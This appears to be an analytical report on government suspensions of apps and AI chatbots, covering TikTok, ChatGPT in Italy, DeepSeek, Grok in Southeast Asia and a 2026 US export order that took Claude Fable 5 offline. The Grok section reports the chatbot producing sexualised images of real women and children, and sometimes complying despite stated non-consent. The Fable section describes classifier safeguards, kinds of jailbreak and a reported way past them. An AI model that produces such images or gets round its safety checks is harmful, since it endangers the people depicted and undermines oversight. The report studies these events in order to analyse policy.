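| TikTok in India | A ministry, under an existing security law | In place since June 2020 | No ending |
| TikTok in the United States | Congress | 14 hours for existing users | Trump promised not to enforce the law, and a sale followed a year later |
| TikTok in Albania | The cabinet, without a law authorising it | 327 days | The government repealed it a month early, citing new safety measures |

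The longest ban, in India, and the shortest, in the United States, both targeted TikTok, an app owned by a company from a rival country. Few voters or politicians in either country wanted to defend a Chinese company, which made TikTok an easy target. The Indian ban lasted because the government treated Chinese ownership as a reason for exclusion, while American law treated it as something ByteDance could change by selling the app. This suggests that an AI suspension over a company's nationality could also last.

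The company's willingness to concede is the best predictor of how the five disputes ended, but it does not predict how long they lasted. X took 39 days to accept terms in Brazil, while Twitter's talks with Nigeria took seven months. Brazil's court was imposing fines and had seized money, whereas Nigeria was a much smaller market for Twitter and had less to threaten it with. X's concessions in Brazil are well documented, but TikTok may have conceded little in Albania.

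The availability of substitutes does little to distinguish these bans, since each left similar services running, unlike Nepal's block on 26 platforms at once. Brazilians could join Bluesky, and Americans could watch short videos on Instagram or YouTube. Substitutes may have their main effect later in a ban. In India, rivals took over TikTok's audience and advertising, so continuing the ban became less disruptive and more businesses benefited from it. In the other countries, the company settled or the government relented before this could happen to the same extent.

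Legislative approval affected how long bans lasted less than one might expect. The only ban with its own act of Congress or parliament produced the shortest outage, while ministers in Nigeria and Albania kept unlawful bans going for months. Congress's vote did protect the American ban in court, where the 2020 orders had failed, and it kept the threat of a ban in place until ByteDance sold. But a president can decline to enforce such a law, and could do the same with the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

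## Regulators' suspensions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Regulators in at least five countries have suspended an AI chatbot or stopped new users from installing it. Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023, Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek in 2025, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026. Five of these six measures ended within eleven weeks, after the company made or promised changes. Italy's order against DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026.

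These regulators used data protection law against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and rules on harmful online content against Grok, so none of them needed a law written for AI.

### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of some credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports. It already had more serious complaints by the time it found that the bug might have affected only 440 Italians.

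On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

The president relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets a regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user has typed, so OpenAI could not obey the order while still serving Italians. A company that ignores such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

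OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023). Because OpenAI suspended the service only in Italy, Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN.

A post on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, complained that the Garante's president had signed the order alone without explaining why the matter was too urgent to wait for his colleagues. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. The Garante's full board nevertheless ratified it on 8 April.

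OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, held a video call with its board on 5 April and then wrote twice, offering to cooperate and asking the Garante to revoke the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists the nine conditions the board set on 11 April. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to bring ChatGPT back. These included publishing a clear privacy notice, letting people object to the use of their data for training, and asking users their age. It had until 15 May to run a public information campaign and until 31 May to submit a plan for verifying ages.

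ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. In ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023), an OpenAI spokesman said the company had "met or clarified" the issues. The Garante had only suspended its order, and it kept the right to take further urgent measures if OpenAI fell short.

### What OpenAI changed

To get ChatGPT's suspension lifted, OpenAI published the privacy notice and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking to have it deleted. It also stopped claiming that its contract with users entitled it to train on their conversations, and relied instead on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made these changes "because a regulator forced the issue".

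ChatGPT came back even though some of OpenAI's changes fell short of the Garante's conditions. The Garante had asked for a way to correct false statements about people, or to delete their data if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching corrections, and offered an email address and the deletion form. The Garante had also asked for an age check that turned away anyone who gave an age under 18, but OpenAI's version admitted users aged 13 to 17 if they said a parent had agreed.

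OpenAI most clearly failed to meet the condition that it run a campaign agreed with the regulator after ChatGPT returned. Its chief technology officer gave a newspaper interview and the company bought space in two newspapers, both without the regulator's prior agreement. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the board ruled that OpenAI had disobeyed this condition. OpenAI blamed the short deadline and its small staff, and said it might have misread the order. It may also have felt less pressure once ChatGPT was available again, though it submitted its age-verification plan on time.

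In the same decision, the Garante described the problem of false information as far from resolved, more than 18 months after ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had argued that no language model could be completely accurate. The Garante had, in effect, accepted warnings and deletion tools instead of insisting on a demand that OpenAI could not meet.

The Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month information campaign. Rome's trial court annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge held that Italy should have transferred the case to Ireland once the Irish data protection authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary there in February 2024. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR (PPC Land, 2026).

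The case concerned the 2024 decision, so the judgment did not make the 2023 suspension unlawful. But it suggests that another suspension would be harder, because an AI company with a recognised base in one EU country now answers mainly to that country's regulator. Other national regulators can still act in an emergency, but the GDPR limits such measures to three months.

### How the Italian ban affected programmers

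In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure what people lose when they can't use a chatbot. They compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where people store and share code. The programmers in Austria and France still had ChatGPT, so they served as the comparison group.

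Their main measure was whether someone published a release, a finished version of a program, on a given day. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the average chance was 2.4 per cent. On the first two working days of the ban, it fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy compared with the other countries:

1.2 / 2.4 = 50 per cent

The effect had disappeared by the third working day. Programmers who listed no organisation had no drop, and neither group showed a significant change in broader measures of activity, such as the amount of code they submitted.

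Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that programmers had lost time looking for ways around the ban. Google searches about VPNs jumped in Italy on the first working day after the ban. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymity network that are harder for websites to detect, rose by about 9 per cent over the week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. These increases are good evidence that some people tried to evade the ban, but they don't measure how many of ChatGPT's Italian users succeeded.

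The same economists later replaced the paper, and the 50 per cent drop is no longer among their findings. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data on more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the first four working days. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output. Italians did close fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project:

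0.45 / 1.42 ≈ 32 per cent fewer

Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to be active in the first two days of the suspension, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down, since beginners find faulty code hard to spot. They also consider that ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

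Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different result after following 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Italians' output fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. The output of the least experienced quarter fell most, by 15.2 per cent, and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced programmers produced about as much as before, though those in the middle group took up fewer new programming languages.

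Bonabi and colleagues think the earlier work missed these losses because it covered only a few days. That can't be the whole explanation, because they got similar results for the ban's first week alone. They analyzed that week separately to check whether evasion of the ban had affected their estimates, assuming few people would have found a VPN so soon, but the Google data suggest that Italians were looking for one on the first working day. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined inexperience differently.

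An average loss of a few per cent is plausible, but the evidence for a much larger one is weak. The results also come from public projects when ChatGPT was four months old. Programmers who now leave whole tasks to AI could lose far more.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot reached millions of downloads within days. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected and where they kept it. The companies replied that the GDPR did not apply to them and that they had already removed the app from Italian stores.

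The Garante restricted DeepSeek on 30 January, citing the same GDPR article it had used against OpenAI. Its public announcement, *Intelligenza artificiale*, describes the order as urgent and immediately effective. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* calls the restriction "definitive", whereas the one on ChatGPT was provisional. The Garante set no conditions like those that had let ChatGPT return.

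Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market, although the service's website stayed open at first and Dataconomy (2025) reported that some people who already had the app were still getting answers. DeepSeek cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate inquiry in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its answers could be false. This did not affect the data protection order.

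South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission negotiated with DeepSeek from the start. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and appointed a local representative. It also accepted the regulator's recommendation to suspend new downloads from 15 February 2025.

The commission then found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. It had also sent users' messages to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the messages to that company on 10 April and revised its privacy policy. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a 72-day suspension.

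The Italian and South Korean regulators acted against DeepSeek within three weeks of each other and had similar concerns. DeepSeek engaged with the South Korean regulator but denied the Italian one's authority, which is probably why only the South Korean measure ended. But South Korea had also asked for much less, since DeepSeek could keep its existing users while it settled the matter.

### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

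In late December 2025 people on X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January 2026 X restricted image generation on the platform to paying users, but this did not satisfy regulators.

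Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok the next day. It called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and relied on a 2020 regulation that makes online platforms responsible for keeping prohibited content off their services. It restored access 22 days later, on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing its new safeguards. The ministry said it would test the safeguards and block Grok again if the company broke the rules.

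Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January. It judged their answers inadequate because they relied mainly on users reporting images after the harm had happened. It restricted Grok on 11 January and lifted the restriction on 23 January, after X confirmed that safeguards were in place.

The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, citing the danger to children. It restored access on 21 January after xAI agreed to remove the image-editing function from the version available there. This block was the shortest and had the most specific remedy.

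The blocks did little to stop people using Grok, because it still worked inside X, where much of the abuse had taken place and where it was most visible.

The blocks may still have put pressure on the company, but they were not the only source of it. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation, and California's attorney general announced another the same day. The Philippine block started after X's announcement, so it can't have caused that change, though it did lead to a local commitment.

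X's safeguards probably did not fully meet the regulators' demands. Reuters reported in early February that its journalists in the United States and Britain had asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and one another. In the first round of tests, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases, sometimes after the journalists had said that the person pictured did not consent. Results might have been different in Southeast Asia, where X had promised stricter settings, but governments there had relied largely on the company's assurances when they restored access.

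### Turkey's order against Grok's posts

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered a block on about 50 of Grok's posts on X, citing public order under Turkey's internet law. The posts included insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder, and to religious values. People could still use the chatbot, although many news reports described the order as a ban on Grok. The transport minister said a complete ban was possible if necessary.

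The Turkish order resembles ordinary social media censorship more than the suspension of a service. Few users had a practical reason to oppose it, because they lost access only to existing answers. The order also could not stop Grok from producing new, similar answers, so the court depended on xAI to change the model.

### Other AI restrictions

The Garante has suspended less well-known services too. In February 2023, two months before its action against ChatGPT, it restricted Replika, an AI companion app, because of the risk to children. In October 2025 it restricted Clothoff, an app that generated fake nude images. Its review of that year's work describes inquiries into deepfakes (Garante Privacy, 2026). There are probably other cases elsewhere, since the main shutdown trackers do not cover them.

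Regulators have also stopped companies from training AI models on people's data while leaving their services running. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection authority persuaded Meta to pause plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts. The pause lasted nearly a year, and Meta resumed with better notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Users lost nothing they relied on in either case, so these restrictions could last without much public opposition.

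### Whether the companies' concessions ended the suspensions

| Suspension | Who cut access | Length | What the company did before it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI | About four weeks | Added notices, ways to object and an age check |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | DeepSeek, which withdrew its app | In force in March 2026 | Has not returned |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | DeepSeek, for new downloads only | 72 days | Stopped one data transfer and revised its privacy policy |
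| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Network operators | 22 days | Described new safeguards in a letter |
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | Network operators | 12 days | Confirmed that safeguards were in place |
| Grok in the Philippines, 2026 | Network operators | 5 days | Agreed to remove image editing locally |

Most of these suspensions ended within weeks, each after the company had offered something. That fits the bargaining prediction better than the other two. OpenAI made its main changes while it was losing Italian users, and no regulator publicly backed down without getting something in return.

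The six cases are weaker evidence for the pattern than their number suggests, because the three Grok blocks concerned the same company, the same scandal and largely the same safeguards, and so amount to little more than one test. As in the TikTok disputes, both sides had reasons to present the outcome as a success, which makes it hard to distinguish a negotiated settlement from a retreat.

The regulators mostly got what was easy for the companies to provide. OpenAI could write a privacy notice in days, and xAI could switch off one function in one country. Resolving the Garante's complaint about false information required a better model, and the complaint was still unresolved when the Garante closed its part of the case. A government worried about a dangerous ability that the company cannot remove would find it harder to reach an acceptable deal.

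Counting only suspensions also leaves out countries where people never had official access. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Iran, North Korea and Russia among the countries where ChatGPT was unavailable. Some of these governments block foreign services, and OpenAI chose not to offer ChatGPT in several of these countries. A service can stay unavailable in this way for years without anyone ordering a suspension or negotiating its end.

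### Why few people protested

None of these suspensions led to large street protests. In Italy some programmers complained online that they had lost part of their daily routine, and others warned that Italian businesses would fall behind. The Southeast Asian blocks drew more attention for being the first against Grok than for any public effort to reverse them.

Low use is a good explanation in Italy's first case. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users there in March 2023, in a country of about 59 million people:

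1.8 / 59 ≈ 3 per cent

Many Italian users had probably started using ChatGPT only a few weeks before Italy suspended it. DeepSeek was even newer when Italy restricted it, so not many people could have come to depend on it. The YouGov survey of Americans suggests that a government suspending a leading chatbot now could not count on low use to limit public opposition.

The ease of switching to another service explains less about Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 than about the later cases. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's chatbot Bard were still accessible, but neither had officially launched in Italy. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, was available there, but most people had to pay for it. Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that programmers had switched to it in large numbers, since output fell by a similar amount whether or not Copilot supported the programming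 language well. In the later cases, DeepSeek and Grok users could switch to ChatGPT or Gemini for free, and Grok users could often still use Grok.

Some people probably agreed with the regulators. Few would publicly defend a tool that was digitally undressing children in images, and xAI could remove that function without taking away what most people used Grok for. The silence over ChatGPT is weaker evidence of consent, because privacy law is a less vivid reason for losing a useful service and determined users could get around the ban rather than protest.

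These explanations overlap too much to be told apart with only six cases. None of the regulators suspended a chatbot that much of the population relied on, had no good substitute for, and couldn't easily keep using despite the block.

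## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

The US order of June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 offline for customers everywhere for almost 19 days. People had got around Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and the blocks on Grok, but nobody could get around this order. The model came back after Anthropic added a safeguard and made several promises, and after officials dropped a demand that security experts considered impossible to meet.

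### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and Fable 5 was for everyone else. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the model from answering if a request looks dangerous.

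Users sometimes find jailbreaks, or ways past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class. Anthropic had said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak. It therefore set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually find nothing dangerous.

By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of the safeguards. Kalshi, a prediction market that also publishes news, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly tried to phone Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and then called US officials. The next day Amodei had three calls with cabinet members, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He argued that Amazon's finding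 did not amount to a jailbreak.

Lutnick sent his letter later that day. He ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

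Officials may have intended the order to take Fable offline for everyone. Amodei reportedly told Lutnick that the order meant Anthropic could not offer the model, and Lutnick replied, "that's the point," according to *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also argues that the government wanted Fable offline for Americans as well as foreigners, and used export controls because it had no law designed for this.

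### How dangerous Fable 5 was

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued in a statement reproduced by the newsletter thezvi that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, unapproved users would have a cyberweapon. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable back on general release once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

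Anthropic thought the finding was minor because the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. It reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

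In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, as the office responsible for such evaluations. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials acted before CAISI had finished testing, or if they worried about what even a rare failure of the safeguards might release.

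There was better evidence that Mythos, the underlying model, was dangerous. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) told Senator Mark Warner that it had broken into "almost all" of the agency's classified test systems "in hours". FutureSearch notes that nobody had verified the claim and that the editor who relayed it warned against taking it literally. Anthropic also already restricted Mythos, so the test result would justify withdrawing Fable only if Amazon's technique gave Fable's users the same abilities, and the published evidence suggests that it did not.

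Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown points to the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A federal judge had temporarily blocked the supply chain risk label that followed that refusal. Brown also asks why a model too dangerous for foreigners, including allies, to use would be safe for Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier dispute.

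On 23 June FutureSearch judged that there was a 52 per cent chance the order was mainly political and a 30 per cent chance officials were mainly worried about foreign access. It considered it much less likely that the order was an honest mistake or that the model was dangerous in anyone's hands. One reason to doubt a purely political explanation is that Amazon raised the alarm even though it had invested in Anthropic.

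### The export-control power

The Commerce Department can privately notify a company that a particular export now needs a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

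The department relied on the idea of a "deemed export" to reach foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the export rules authorize the order. Lutnick cited a regulation that covers military intelligence users from only some countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order applied to people from every country. The rules also partly support Rasser's point that foreign users never receive the software. The department treats cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not the same as its release.

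The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay compares this with recovering a program's source code from its object code, the form a computer runs. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the rule on deemed exports explicitly excludes object code. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

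Rozenshtein suggests that another route is to treat some of the model's answers as controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular kinds of answers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

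The order was hard to challenge in court. A company that objects to a federal agency's decision would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. But 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts most export-control decisions from the Act's rules on procedure and judicial review. A challenger therefore has to show that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution, and courts rarely rule against the government on those grounds when national security is involved. FutureSearch estimated a 14 per cent chance that a court would block or narrow the order by the end of 2026.

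Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, saying it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to block its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reports. One of its arguments relied on the exception for "informational materials" that had helped TikTok in 2020. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

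### Pressure from users, experts and Congress

*Restore public access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), a petition created on 13 June, asked the government to publish its technical evidence, treat all AI companies alike and restore the model. Its page shows 49 signatures, although Anthropic had described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Other petitions may have attracted more support, but there is no sign that ordinary users' complaints influenced the officials involved.

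Alex Stamos, a prominent security expert, compared the shutdown to a death penalty for a speeding ticket. More than a hundred cybersecurity researchers signed an open letter arguing that the order rested on a misunderstanding of the technology and would help attackers more than it stopped them.

Security experts may have had some influence on the government. At first it wanted guardrails that were close to "jailbreak-proof", but by 18 June officials had accepted that no model could be jailbreak-proof, as the experts had been saying. This was the clearest change in the government's position while Fable was offline. But Anthropic had made the same point publicly on the first evening, and its staff were meeting officials that week, so we can't tell whether the experts or the company changed officials' minds.

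Members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the order's legal and technical basis, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Kessler answered questions at the House hearing in mid-July, after the order had ended. Neither the request nor the hearing seems to have affected when Fable came back. The hearing did establish that the government had sent its letter without a formal review by other departments, which Kessler said was not required.

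### Pressure from allies

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Gillies and Ma (2026) report in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* that Canada's prime minister warned of "overreliance on certain models" the day before the summit. Carney did not blame Washington and said that nobody had done anything wrong. But Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the US were "quite annoyed and upset".

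President Emmanuel Macron of France called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he thought it was good that American officials recognised the danger of advanced AI, according to Newsday (2026). He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that leaders at the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models.

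The allies did not get an exemption. FutureSearch reports that the administration called the idea "completely illogical". Lutnick partly relaxed the order nine days after the summit, but mainly for American organisations. The allies had limited leverage and were not entirely united. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. Euronews (2026) wrote that European capitals were far from agreeing how much to spend on reducing their dependence.

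Amodei's meeting with President Trump at the summit may have helped Anthropic in another way. In an interview published on 19 June, Trump said he might have considered Anthropic a national security threat a week earlier but no longer did, according to Reuters' *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat* (2026). The Miami Herald's *White House reassesses perceived Anthropic danger* attributes his change of tone to the meeting rather than to any progress in the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) also quotes Trump praising Amodei for responding "very quickly", so Anthropic's prompt compliance may have strengthened its position in the talks. But the order stayed in force for another 11 days despite the president's goodwill.

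### Customers and investors

When Fable went offline, some developers found that their automated tasks had stopped halfway. Companies hurried to replace the model with rivals, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The switching gave the government a reason to settle, since it wanted American companies to lead in AI, and also hurt Anthropic, which was losing work to competitors.

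Anthropic had another reason to settle quickly. Earlier in June it had filed confidentially to go public, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the government could have disrupted those plans. The risk of officials switching off its models again could have disrupted them too.

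FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tried to estimate the damage on 18 June by comparing its forecasts from before and after the order:

| Forecast | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of a share sale before 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |
| Market value 90 days after the sale, central estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
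| Market value 90 days after the sale, pessimistic estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The central estimate of Anthropic's value rose because SpaceX's shares had just sold for a high price, not because of the order. The forecasters thought the order had mainly made bad outcomes more likely. Anthropic could still sell its other models, but it would have to warn investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. After Fable returned, FutureSearch raised the pessimistic estimate to about $720 billion.

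Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast. The suspension evidently did not delay the sale much, if at all. But Anthropic could not have known this in June, and the uncertainty gave it a reason to make concessions.

### How the two sides reached a deal

On 13 June the thezvi newsletter said that a quick settlement depended on what the government wanted from Anthropic. The company could probably fix one jailbreak within days, but no company could guarantee that nobody would ever find another.

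The government began closer to the second position. It wanted nearly perfect guardrails and a full account of the roughly 50 to 150 organisations that had received access to Mythos. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, according to Fortune (2026), and in-person meetings continued through the following week. By 18 June the two sides had started working on a way to grade how serious a jailbreak is, to help officials decide when to intervene.

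The first models came back on 26 June, when Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations using Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Axios reported the next day that Fable still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, although other agencies had already decided it was safe to release.

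On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

### Who conceded what

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported, and it does so in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

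Anthropic's promises went well beyond this one flaw. It would give officials earlier access to models that push forward abilities relevant to national security, and tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks and misuse. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks based on four questions:

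1. How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
2. For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
3. How much effort does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
4. How easily can someone else find the technique?

By this standard, Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale could therefore protect Anthropic from another order like this one and give the government a reason to act in more serious cases.

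The government dropped its demand for nearly perfect guardrails and lifted the entire restriction on foreign users. The legal restriction on Mythos became an informal one, since Anthropic says it still coordinates with officials on widening access even though no licence is required.

If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw, the order achieved something that an ordinary request had not. Bove, citing Politico, says only that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which Anthropic never agreed to do. Some of Anthropic's promises built on existing practice. The company had been testing models with the government before release for almost two years, and an executive order of 2 June had already asked AI companies to share advanced models up to 30 days early. Its promises of larger research teams and computing power look more like new concessions.

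I think this was a modest bargain, but the government may also have planned to lift the order within weeks. One official told Axios at the start that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could happen "in the next few weeks". If that was the order's main aim, it may have ended roughly on schedule, and the concessions mattered less. Nobody has shown that the government finished this work by the end of June.

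### What forecasters expected

The forecasts made during the suspension were fairly good on timing but poor on who would get Fable back:

| Forecast | Date made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi traders: 57% chance of a return before 1 July | Mid-June | Missed by a day |
| Kalshi traders: 67% chance before 10 July | Mid-June | Happened |
| FutureSearch: as likely as not to return to Americans by 12 July | 18 June | Returned on 1 July |
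| FutureSearch: as likely as not to return to Americans by 9 July | 23 June | Returned on 1 July |
| FutureSearch: about 5% chance that foreign users would have access by 1 July | 23 June | Happened |

Kalshi's figures show how much a single day can matter when judging a forecast. The traders' estimate for a return between 1 and 9 July was:

67 − 57 = 10 per cent

Fable returned in that period. If Anthropic had restored it a day earlier, the traders' forecasts would have looked much better. They were broadly right to expect a short suspension, but they lost confidence. By 25 June, traders on Kalshi and a rival market, Polymarket, put the chance of a return by 1 July at about 30 per cent.

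FutureSearch grades its own forecast as good on three of its four main calls, including its prediction that a negotiated compromise was the most likely ending. This seems generous. The compromise it described would have restored Fable only to Americans, after identity checks, and FutureSearch thought many foreign customers might have to wait until 2027. Instead, everyone regained access on the same day.

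FutureSearch made that mistake because it assumed that an order about nationality meant the government cared about nationality. Officials instead removed the whole restriction once Anthropic had dealt with the reported flaw. This fits Transformer's view that the foreign-user rule was mainly a way to get the model offline. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the new safeguard made officials less worried about foreign users.

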